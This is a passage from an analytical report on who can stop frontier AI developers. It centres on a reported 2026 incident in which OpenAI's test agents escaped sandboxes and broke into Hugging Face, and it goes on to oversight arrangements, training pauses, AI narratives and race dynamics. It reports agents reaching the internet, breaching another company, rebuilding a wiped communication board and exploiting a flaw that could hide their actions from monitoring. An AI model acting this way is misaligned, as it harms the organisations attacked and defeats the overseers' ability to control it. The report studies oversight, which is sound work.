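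Three of the four researchers behind the proposal disclose that they work on tools for this sort of decision review, so they have an interest in its adoption. They also concede that none of these theories shows that the measures would work.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The dates below come from three news reports: *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone), *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), and *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* (The Decoder).

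| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| By 26 May | An internal OpenAI team saw that models under test had reached the internet | Nobody grasped the wider significance |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerted on-call staff to agents moving around OpenAI's network | They decided that the evaluation need not stop |
| 11–13 July | Agents were inside Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face dealt with the attack and brought in the FBI |
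| 16 July | OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible | Hugging Face published an account blaming an "autonomous AI agent system" |
| 18–19 July | OpenAI employees found clues in internal logs | The two companies spoke on about 20 July |
| 26 August | OpenAI conceded that early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" | It published a technical report |

OpenAI had 46 days from the first observation to the break-in, and 14 days from the alert. The on-call staff apparently had the authority to stop the evaluation, since they considered it and decided against it. They seem to have lacked the information that institutional control also requires. Putting one of them in charge of the decision would have changed little unless that person had also known what the other team saw in May and had time to connect it to the alert.

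OpenAI's habits made that connection less likely. The Decoder reports that one employee told TIME that models had broken out of sandboxes before and "we always try to patch them". A high-reliability organisation would have asked why it kept happening. OpenAI once rebuilt the service that the agents had been using to communicate and wiped their message board. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, the agents built a new board within days of the evaluations restarting. People familiar with OpenAI's training told Reuters that the company often ran many evaluations at once, produced more data than employees could always follow, and did not monitor the evaluation system by default.

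The decision of 27 June may look worse in hindsight than it was. On-call staff receive many alerts, and if most similar ones had proved harmless, letting the evaluation run could have been reasonable. To judge the decision fairly, we would need to know how many similar alerts had proved harmless and what reasons the staff gave at the time. A decision record would preserve roughly this information.

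OpenAI could not warn Hugging Face because it did not know that its own agents were the attackers. Outsiders depended on OpenAI for the most important dates. Reuters had traced the first escape attempts to 9 July, but the company's own report later moved the first sign back to May. A supervisor in the building probably would not have prevented the break-in just by being there, because they would have seen the same alert as the company. A supervisor whose job included comparing incidents across teams might have done better.

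The agents did much of their work on Hugging Face within 13 hours of starting. No board could have gathered its evidence and met in that time. A rule agreed beforehand, such as halting any evaluation whose agents reach the internet, would not have required a meeting and could first have been applied in May.

In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up, says the immediate lesson of the incident is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. The panel is more concerned that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do, so halting this incident does not show that people could halt more capable agents. It defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. By that definition, OpenAI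 did lose control for a time, although it could shut the agents down once it understood what was happening.

In *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the same panel adds that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to spot every emerging pattern. This is a good reason for AI companies to report near misses to an outside body, as airlines do. OpenAI could not fully learn even from its own incidents that summer, and its competitors knew less about them.

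### Dismissals after the investigation

OpenAI let two outside groups examine internal records of the incident: METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risk of people losing control of AI, and Redwood Research, which works on similar problems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* notes that METR had agreed to a brief review of set questions rather than a search for root causes.

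Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had worked on the investigation. Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job.

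OpenAI denies that safety concerns had anything to do with its firing of three safety researchers. Its statement, quoted in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, says an investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, including a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and both accounts may be partly true, since someone can raise a legitimate concern and also mishandle a document.

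The dismissals' effect on colleagues doesn't depend much on OpenAI's motives. Employees who haven't seen the evidence may conclude that it is risky to speak frankly with evaluators, who rely on such contact to learn what the files leave out. Toyota's rule similarly works only if workers believe that nobody will punish them for pulling the cord. The researchers addressed their letter to OpenAI's board and three internal safety bodies. OpenAI had investigated and decided the matter itself, so no independent person could tell the remaining staff whether the dismissals were fair.

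The internal checks may also have changed. According to an AI-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), OpenAI dissolved the team that monitored catastrophic risks and gave its duties to other groups. The entry is weak evidence, and moving the work closer to the engineers might improve the monitoring. But it would also make it harder to tell who in the company is responsible for objecting.

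### Who else can stop a developer

By December 2026, several arrangements placed some check on frontier developers, but most gave the people doing the checking no power to stop anything.

| Arrangement | Who pays the checkers | Who can replace them | What they can stop | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' own policies | The developer | The developer | Training, testing and release | OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 |
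| Embedded evaluators | The developer or the evaluator's own funders | The developer chooses them | Nothing | They have no stop to use |
| White House accord | Left to the companies | Left to the companies | Nothing by force of law | It rests on voluntary promises |
| California's SB 53 | The state | Voters elect the attorney general | Nothing directly, but the state can seek fines | In force since January 2026 |
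| EU AI Act | The public | The European Parliament can remove the whole Commission | The supply of a model in the EU | Enforcement powers began in August 2026 |

A developer's own policy covers more than any other constraint, but it is the least binding because the company can rewrite it. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. No outsider had to agree to the change, so in principal–agent terms, the agent rewrote its own instructions. Anthropic may still have had good reasons, and a promise that it would not have kept was worth little.

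Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work within an AI company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to give them access like an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same. Amodei also said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two people who knew about the talks. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before decided what to publish, but that it kept the right to approve reports from new ones.

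Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Accenture, through its AI business Faculty. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will pay for the evaluation, and the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture may still do honest work, but a harsh report could cost it more than the evaluation fee. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money, which would avoid financial dependence on Anthropic but leave the company in control of access.

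OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes their terms:

- **Apollo Research** has a team of six for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice.
- **METR** will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed something broader.
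- **Transluce** has six weeks to assess the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- **Goodfire** will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

thezvi welcomes the agreements, which nobody forced OpenAI to sign, but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise. The pilots are short, the evaluators cannot read the company's internal chat, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. METR had asked to analyse internal incidents like the Hugging Face one.

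Apollo's terms on publication are better than the October reports suggested. OpenAI can ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. However, Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Under such terms, an evaluator investigating the alert of 27 June might learn from the on-call staff why they let the test continue, but be unable to report the reason. Apollo could at least say that OpenAI had declined to confirm something.

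OpenAI presents these agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, which leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed in late September. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the companies promised to monitor their systems and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord may bring in companies that had promised less, but it lets each company satisfy the promise with a narrow review, and a company that ignores the findings faces no consequences.

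Public law adds stronger constraints but leaves large gaps. California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, which is small compared with a frontier developer's revenue. The statute also protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or within the company. Talking to an outside evaluator is neither, so the statute might not have helped the researchers at OpenAI.

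The European Commission has the strongest power in the table. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and Article 101 allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers suit a product on the European market, but withdrawing a model comes too late to prevent harm during testing. An unreleased model carried out most of the Hugging Face break-in, and Constantin notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover it.

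Some governments want to go further. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, 22 countries declared at the UN in September that AI must remain under human direction and signalled that the world needs an independent supervisory body. The declaration doesn't create this body, and most frontier developers are in the United States, whose government settled for the voluntary accord later that month.

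### OpenAI's pauses

Rosenbacke and colleagues write that companies, capital and countries are arranged so that no one is positioned to say no. OpenAI's conduct in 2026 shows that this is too strong:

- **August:** OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety, as Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported. Axios put the pause in training for deployment at two weeks.
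- **September:** After a research model gained limited internet access, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, by its own account in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.
- **Late September:** OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Reuters relayed this from the Wall Street Journal.

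Somebody at OpenAI could evidently say no, and did so more than once. The best evidence is that the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, giving up a product launch because of its own test results. The pauses also show that stopping was technically possible. They don't answer the rest of the first question, since news accounts of the September pause attribute it to the company and name no person who ordered it or approved the restart.

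These stops amount to public control only if OpenAI would have had to stop even against its wishes. In August and September, stopping was probably in the company's interest. Its agents had attacked another business, and another serious incident could have brought lawsuits, regulation and the loss of customers. Public control matters most when a company expects to profit from a risk that others will bear. The pauses are weak evidence of what would happen then, because stopping mostly served both safety and the company's interests.

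Nobody answerable to the public had to agree that OpenAI had met the conditions for resuming training, or could have extended the pause. The company decided what it had to fix, used teams of AI agents to test the repairs, and resumed training on 1 October. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported the company's announcement of 23 October, so anyone who thought the repairs inadequate could not object until three weeks after training had restarted. The agents' tests did find real flaws, and OpenAI may well have been right to resume.

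A company's decision can serve the public without the public controlling it. A factory that closes a leaking valve protects its neighbours, but they have control only if an inspector could have ordered the valve shut when the factory wanted it open. By that standard, OpenAI's decisions to stop were corporate self-restraint, which is valuable but may not last.

### The case for internal engineering and voluntary audit

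Some people in the industry argue that companies should focus on getting the engineering right and let independent evaluators ask questions, as auditors do with financial accounts. This argument has considerable merit, because only insiders can react within minutes, and they know their systems best. Kumari points out in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that in-house tests can find weaknesses during training, when developers can still correct them. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own evaluation transcripts and found three cases, later four, in which its models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. An outside inspector would have struggled to do this search without the company's help.

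Voluntary review has also produced findings that a company might have preferred to avoid. On 22 October, METR and Redwood described several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, though the two groups had not verified this. The groups probably made OpenAI safer even though they had no power to stop it. If they had had that power, OpenAI might have assigned lawyers to deal with them instead of engineers to help them.

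The limits of evaluation are a harder problem for advocates of a stop. Alex Mallen of Redwood told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative outside the settings in which researchers tested the model. If so, a supervisor who relied on such tests would sometimes halt safe work and sometimes let dangerous work proceed. Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that no threshold avoids both errors. But the developer relies on much the same tests when it decides to go ahead, so their weakness is no reason to leave the decision to the developer, which gains most from a favourable reading.

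Bank supervision is the usual precedent for oversight that starts without a law. Before the United States had a central bank, the New York clearing house, an association of banks, examined its members when rumours spread and published what it found. Membership was voluntary, but the association could suspend or expel a bank that failed an examination. The agreements with embedded evaluators contain no such penalty. Developers could add one by contract, for example by agreeing not to sell a model until a jointly funded body has confirmed that the review is complete.

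Speed is also a reason to divide the work between the company and outsiders. When agents are already attacking someone's servers, the engineers on duty have to stop them, and waiting for an outsider's approval would only delay them. The decision to resume training is slower. OpenAI took 11 days over it in September, which would have given an outside team time to check the repairs first.

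## How narratives about AI affect what people try to control

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, while the GDPR gives a rejected loan applicant rights against a single automated decision. Lawmakers wanted to control AI in both cases but had different dangers in mind. Several scholars argue that people get their sense of the danger partly from stories about AI, and that these stories influence which systems get oversight and who oversees them. Boine's *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy* makes a particularly strong version of this claim, describing stories as central drivers of AI law, but the evidence so far supports a weaker one.

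### Narratives, frames, expectations and imaginaries

Researchers who study these stories use four overlapping terms:

- A **narrative** connects events into a story with causes, characters and a likely ending, such as the story that AI will cure most diseases if governments leave engineers alone.
- A **frame** is a way of presenting an issue that emphasises some aspects of it. A journalist can present the same hiring software as a way to save time or as a threat to fair treatment.
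- An **expectation** is a belief about what a technology will be able to do. People often act on it before it comes true, for example by investing.
- A **sociotechnical imaginary** is a larger vision of a good society that science and technology will help to bring about.

Sheila Jasanoff defines imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". They rest on shared ideas of a social order that advances in science and technology could create, and that would in turn support further advances. A vision is therefore an imaginary only if a group shares it, lasting institutions sustain it, and people act it out in public through speeches, laws or projects.

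In *Minding the gap(s)*, Sartori and Bocca (2022) treat narratives as the building blocks of imaginaries, with the early internet as an example. In the 1970s, people in universities, the military and the technology industry shared ideas about freedom and open access, and the decentralised network reflected those ideas.

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in 2023. It easily meets the requirement of public performance because he wrote it as a creed, with sentence after sentence beginning "We believe". Many people in Silicon Valley presumably share its view that more technology can solve any material problem. But the manifesto committed no public money and placed no obligations on officials, so the only institution clearly behind it was Andreessen's own investment firm.

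At a White House summit in May 2018, the Trump administration presented AI as a product of free markets and American ingenuity. According to HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, the American AI strategy of that year reported that federal investment in unclassified AI research had grown by over 40 per cent since 2015, when it was $1.1 billion. The government had also loosened rules on self-driving cars, drones and medical diagnostics. It is less clear that Americans in general shared the administration's vision of AI, and a strategy document cannot show that they did. HIIG describes national AI strategies as grandiose and rather vague about how to achieve their aims, yet often backed by vast funding, which is the main difference between them and a manifesto.

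Jasanoff's word "desirable" fits badly with stories about catastrophe, so Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026) widen the concept in *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism* to include shared ideas of which risks to avoid.

### Which risks get attention

A narrative could affect control by directing attention to some risks rather than others. For *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and sorted the hopes and fears they found into four pairs. Sartori and Bocca link each pair to an area of life.

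| Hope | Parallel fear | Area |
|---|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: people lose their identity | Medicine |
| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: people become redundant | Work |
| Gratification: AI fulfils people's desires | Alienation: people become redundant to each other | Relationships |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: AI turns against people | War |

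In Cave and Dihal's account, whether a hope about AI turns into the matching fear depends on who has control. A worker who decides which tasks to hand to a machine may enjoy the ease, but she may lose her job if her employer decides. Of the fears they describe, only uprising requires a machine to rebel. A government that thought mainly about uprisings might therefore fund off switches, which would not help people who had lost their jobs. Their survey shows which stories were available, but not how many people believed them or what laws followed.

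A risk that attracts attention can also determine what officials measure. President Biden's 2023 order on AI set a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, above which extra duties applied. This covers the largest training runs but not a small model that flags welfare claims. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) see the threshold as resting on an assumption that more computing power means more danger. The threshold is also practical, because officials can estimate computing power before a model exists but usually cannot estimate harm that early.

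Critics say that existential-risk narratives, which warn that AI could cause human extinction or a comparable disaster, distract from harms happening now. A 2023 *Nature* editorial took this view and called such narratives "fearmongering". Some experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) thought these stories were important but worried that they were so vivid and easy to discuss that they might crowd out more pressing issues.

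*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. They worried much more about immediate risks than existential ones. According to the University of Zurich, where both researchers work, people stayed alert to present threats even after reading apocalyptic warnings.

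This is good evidence that existential-risk stories do not make the public care less about present harms. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That goes too far, because critics may also mean that existential risk takes up research money or legislators' time, which are scarcer than the public's capacity to worry. An experiment with headlines cannot test that. Britain's AI Security Institute shows that one organisation can work on both, since Oldenburg and Papyshev report that its agenda covers loss of control as well as bias and misuse, although the agenda doesn't show how the institute divides its budget.

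### Presenting AI as inevitable

A second proposed mechanism is that people stop considering whether to use AI because they think it is coming anyway. Bareis and Katzenbach (2021), in *Talking AI into Being*, looked for this in 14 strategy papers, speeches and other official texts from China, the United States, France and Germany, dated between July 2017 and June 2021. They found much the same story in all four countries:

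1. AI is a historic force, either a break with everything before it or the next chapter in a glorious past.
2. The nation must adopt AI because its rivals will. A German strategy paper warned that in digitalisation "the fast beat the slow".
3. Nobody knows exactly what will happen, so there is reason for both hope and fear.
4. The country therefore needs leaders to steer it through.

Bareis and Katzenbach point out that the steps don't fit together well. If AI is an overwhelming force, a president may not be able to steer it much. They think the inconsistency helps politicians, who can treat the arrival of AI as beyond debate and still claim credit for managing it.

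The four governments told a similar story but wanted different things from AI.

| Country | Main uses in the strategy | Values it appeals to |
|---|---|---|
| China | Monitoring, forecasting and early warning across society | Social stability under strong state leadership |
| France | Early detection of disease, zero-emission transport | Humanism and moral responsibility |
| Germany | Competitive manufacturing | Participation and self-determination |
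| United States | Economic growth, support for American workers | Free markets and national greatness |

These differences show that the governments still saw choices to make, though mostly about how to use AI rather than whether to. In HIIG's *I miss imaginaries that spell out ideas of AI* (2019), Katzenbach regretted the lack of explicit visions of AI as a public good. The common story is striking in countries with such different politics, but the choice of documents partly explains it, since a government that thought AI unimportant would have been unlikely to publish a strategy for it.

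The claim that AI is inevitable is partly true, because no country can stop all the others from developing it. Whether competition leaves developers no choice is a separate question. The fact that AI will exist does not mean that a particular office must use it. A council can be certain that AI will spread and still forbid its benefits office from using a risk score. Ben Green's proposal for public review depends on this distinction, because an agency that thinks adoption is inevitable will treat the required justification as paperwork.

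### From promise to requirement

Narratives can also attract money, which then makes it harder to change course. Sociologists of technology, whose work Bareis and Katzenbach draw on, describe a sequence in which someone presents an option as a promise, others invest in it, the promise becomes a requirement, and people eventually treat it as a necessity.

Suppose a minister promises every school an AI tutor by 2030 and spends half the budget on software. A trial then finds that pupils learn no more with the tutor. Officials could still cancel the project, but that would waste the money already spent and embarrass the minister, so they are likely to ask how to improve the tutor rather than whether schools need one.

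Bareis and Katzenbach call the result lock-in. They say only that it might happen, and the documents they studied record what governments promised, not what came of those promises. American policy since then gives mixed support. The goal of American leadership in AI survived from the first Trump administration through Biden's to the second, as we would expect if lock-in had occurred. But the rules changed, as the Trump administration turned away from Biden's approach in January 2025. The goal could also have survived because each administration valued leadership, rather than because it felt trapped by earlier spending. And the 2018 strategy reported growth in research funding since 2015, which was before Trump took office, so his administration's narrative cannot have caused all of it.

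### Crediting machines with human decisions

China's 2017 plan stated that the rapid development of AI "will profoundly change human society". The phrase leaves out the people who build AI, buy it or decide where to use it. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that when officials, companies and journalists talk this way, people seem able to do no more than adapt to AI or soften its effects. This matters for control because a council can question the manager who bought a particular system, but nobody can question or overrule a historical force.

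The Hugging Face break-in shows how an accurate story can have this effect. AI agents did break into the company's systems, but a report limited to that fact would omit the OpenAI staff who saw an alert two weeks earlier and decided to let the evaluation run, and whoever decided not to monitor the evaluation system by default. Without those details, readers might conclude that the agents need better training without also asking about staffing and who reads the alerts.

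An account that mentioned only OpenAI's managers would also be misleading, because the agents took steps that nobody had told them to take. The criticism applies best to claims about AI in general, since "AI" in that sense doesn't do anything until particular people use particular systems.

### Three positions on who should have control

Oldenburg and Papyshev compared three texts, each from a different camp in the debate about AI risk. They asked what future each text presents as desirable or frightening, which groups and values it favours, what role it gives science and technology, and how much power people have to change course. Each position is more persuasive when its holders explain it than when its opponents summarise it.

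The existential-risk text is *The Problem* (2025) by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. MIRI argues that companies are trying to build AI that pursues goals and surpasses people in ability, without taking the problem of giving it safe goals seriously enough. It argues that a system with the wrong goals would have reason to gather resources and remove people who might interfere. MIRI therefore wants governments to create an international "off switch" that could halt development. It gives control to governments acting together because it thinks competition drives the danger, and if one country or company stopped alone, the others would keep racing.

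Andreessen's manifesto represents accelerationism, the view that people should develop technology as fast as possible. He argues that everything good comes from growth and that only technology can keep growth going indefinitely. He believes markets discover what people need better than any central authority can. He also argues that delay harms people, such as patients who die waiting for a treatment that AI could have helped to find. He would leave control with the people who build and buy technology, and he treats regulators mainly as an obstacle.

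*Research Philosophy* (2022) is a critical text by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies AI together with the communities it affects. DAIR holds that research should start from what communities need, not from market demand or technical possibility. In this view, control belongs largely to the people affected. They should help choose the problem and design the research, and researchers should pay them for this work. They should also be able to refuse a harmful system, even if engineers could build it.

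MIRI mainly wants to control the training of the most capable models, whereas DAIR is concerned with what researchers build and whether anyone should use it. These aims are compatible, since a city could let claimants reject a risk score while governments agreed on limits on frontier training. Andreessen conflicts more sharply with both, because he would restrain the regulators instead.

Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three texts are deterministic, meaning that they present the future as fixed unless people adopt one particular remedy. This seems unfair, because a future that people can change is not fixed. A doctor who warns that a patient will die of sepsis without antibiotics is not being fatalistic. The better criticism is that each text allows too few remedies. For instance, MIRI might be right about the danger but wrong that only a global halt would prevent it.

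Using one text to represent a movement creates a further problem. Some people who fear extinction from AI prefer safety research or embedded evaluators to a halt. The texts also differ in kind, since DAIR's is a statement about how to do research rather than a plan for governing AI. Oldenburg and Papyshev say that critical scholarship suggests reform is futile, but also that it favours regulation and has informed the EU's AI Act. These descriptions may fit different scholars, which is a reason to sample more than one. Oldenburg and Papyshev call their study a snapshot of current visions.

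### Whether the story is true

Analysts of narratives often set aside whether the narratives are true. Bareis and Katzenbach quote the communication scholar Vincent Mosco's remark that myths are "neither true nor false, but living or dead". This approach helps explain why a story spreads, but it can't settle whether officials should act on it. If MIRI is right about the risk of extinction, attention to that risk is not a distraction, however dramatic the story sounds.

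*Big bang, low bar* (2024) objects to the *Nature* editorial on the grounds that the worse a possible outcome is, the less likely it has to be to deserve serious discussion. Calling existential risk speculative is therefore not enough reason to dismiss it, since a small chance of a very large loss can justify precautions. However, this principle doesn't determine how much control is worth its drawbacks, and someone can invent a catastrophic story to support almost any policy.

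What counts as far-fetched also changes. In 2022, Sartori and Bocca thought the popular hopes and fears were somewhat disconnected from what AI could plausibly do. Four years later, OpenAI's agents broke into another company, and by the UN panel's definition OpenAI lost control of them for a time. The incident was both a present harm and a loss of control, so it doesn't fit either side's division between real and speculative risks. It was not an uprising, however, and it does not show that extinction is likely.

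Oldenburg and Papyshev want governments to rely less on grand stories. They propose recording the harms and benefits that AI actually causes, trying out rules on a small scale, and revising them with public participation. Their model for long-term risk is nuclear power, where the American regulator updated its rules after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima. This approach suits risk scores and hiring software well. MIRI would reply that people cannot learn from an accident that nobody survives, and Oldenburg and Papyshev leave that dispute open.

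### Whether narratives change policy

Similar wording in two texts does not show that one influenced the other. Oldenburg and Papyshev find accelerationist rhetoric in President Trump's January 2025 order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. This rhetoric need not have come from Andreessen's 2023 manifesto, because the Trump official Michael Kratsios had already promised at the 2018 summit to remove barriers to AI innovation "wherever and whenever we can". Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that they do not know how such ideas reach policymakers, and suggest interviewing the people involved.

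Responses to public consultations are closer to the policy process because people write them to influence a particular law. Oldenburg and Papyshev summarise a 2023 study in which Bakiner analysed 302 responses to the draft AI Act. The respondents disagreed about what AI is and how it relates to society, how far law can or should guide technology, and how much lawmakers should intervene. Groups described their concerns differently, and they disagreed with lawmakers about what AI's characteristics meant for regulation. This shows that several imaginaries competed for influence over the Act. Finding out which succeeded would require comparing the responses with the changes between the draft and the final text.

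Oleart and Flores Moleón do something similar with three EU documents. The 2019 ethics guidelines spread responsibility across developers, executives, regulators and citizens, and warned against reducing ethics to ticking boxes. The 2024 AI Act puts most duties on providers and deployers. Companies that sign the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in 2025, agree to define which systemic risks are acceptable and to document how they manage them, under the supervision of the EU's AI Office. Oleart and Flores Moleón conclude that the EU has come to treat AI as inevitable, generally good and manageable by technical means, and has made large technology companies partly responsible for governing it.

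The first two documents are linked, since the AI Act refers back to the guidelines. The rest of the interpretation is more open to doubt. Oleart and Flores Moleón note that the technology industry spends more on lobbying in Brussels than any other, so companies may have obtained favourable rules through money and access rather than through a shared vision. A technical code would also contain more procedures than an ethics guideline, whatever its drafters imagined. The AI Act bans some uses outright, so its drafters did not think every use of AI was inevitable.

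Studies of public opinion suggest which stories might build support for control. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public mobilisation because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle to connect extinction with their own lives. Concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health, which agrees with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people worry more about immediate risks. But Trippenbach and colleagues work for advocacy and campaigning organisations, which have a practical interest in finding messages that work. A message that raises concern also may not lead anyone to support a law.

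*Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) analyses survey data using a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how answers to different questions depend on each other. Support for legal rules on AI depended largely on whether people thought existing EU regulation was adequate. Political ideology and emotion seemed to matter more among people who saw AI mainly as a risk, while those who saw it as an opportunity relied more on their view of the policies themselves. A story about danger might therefore have little effect on support for regulation among people who believe the law already deals with that danger. As this was a survey and not an experiment, wanting stricter laws could also lead people to judge the current ones inadequate.

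None of these studies tested what officials do. Public perception has changed European law before, though. Sartori and Bocca report that in 2015 the EU gave wider powers to restrict genetically modified crops because consumers had come to see them as riskier, not because of new scientific data. An experiment could give officials the same facts about AI with different stories and compare the rules they recommend, although they would face no consequences for their recommendations.

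Events seem to have mattered more than stories in 2026. People had warned for years about losing control of AI, but OpenAI's pauses and the White House accord came within three months of the Hugging Face break-in. The older stories may still have affected what people asked for afterwards. The accord promised internal monitoring and outside evaluators, which fit the worry that a system might escape control. People who shared DAIR's concerns might instead have asked for a way to refuse such systems, or for a say in whether companies build them.

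## Does competition leave developers no choice?

In September 2026, the heads of several frontier developers said that AI was advancing too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. People make the same argument about countries. It has three premises:

1. If one developer pauses, its rivals will continue.
2. The developer that paused will lose its lead.
3. The world will be no safer, because somebody else will build the same systems.

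According to this argument, no company or country can slow down by itself without losing out to competitors. This is more specific than the claim that AI is inevitable because it depends on the incentives of particular companies and governments. We can therefore check whether they have those incentives and whether anyone could change them.

### What companies and governments said

The best-known version is *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), which gives two reasons for slowing down. He says AI has advanced much faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps to build its successors. He also fears that within 6 to 12 months, agents like those that attacked Hugging Face could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little about controlling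 dangerous models from the weak ones they had, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. By "pacing" he means taking enough time to make models safe and have outsiders confirm it, not halting training. The essay links the phrase to an employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*.

Amodei's plan starts with embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on limits, and finally their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, the second step would include an antitrust waiver, and the third has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Amodei considers the higher levels unlikely and thinks the perceived need to stay ahead of China limits how much democracies can slow down. He believes companies can escape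 the race by agreement but is much less hopeful about countries.

The heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the general direction. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had a different emphasis in August, when he called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals" (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). A limit on everyone's speed might benefit the company in the lead, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to Amodei setting the pace because his company is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

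Neither the US nor the Chinese government welcomed the idea of slowing down. Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026) reports that President Trump opposed it on the grounds that the United States could not afford to lose its lead, and that he said "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times*, which accused Amodei of trying to protect Washington's "monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology".

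### Two games

Game theory studies decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Suppose two developers each choose whether to slow down or race, without knowing what the other will do. The table shows one developer's payoffs in two games, with higher numbers better. The other developer faces the same payoffs.

| What happens | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Both slow down | 3 | 4 |
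| I race and my rival slows down | 4 | 3 |
| I slow down and my rival races | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |

The games differ only in whether a developer would rather win the race or have both sides slow down.

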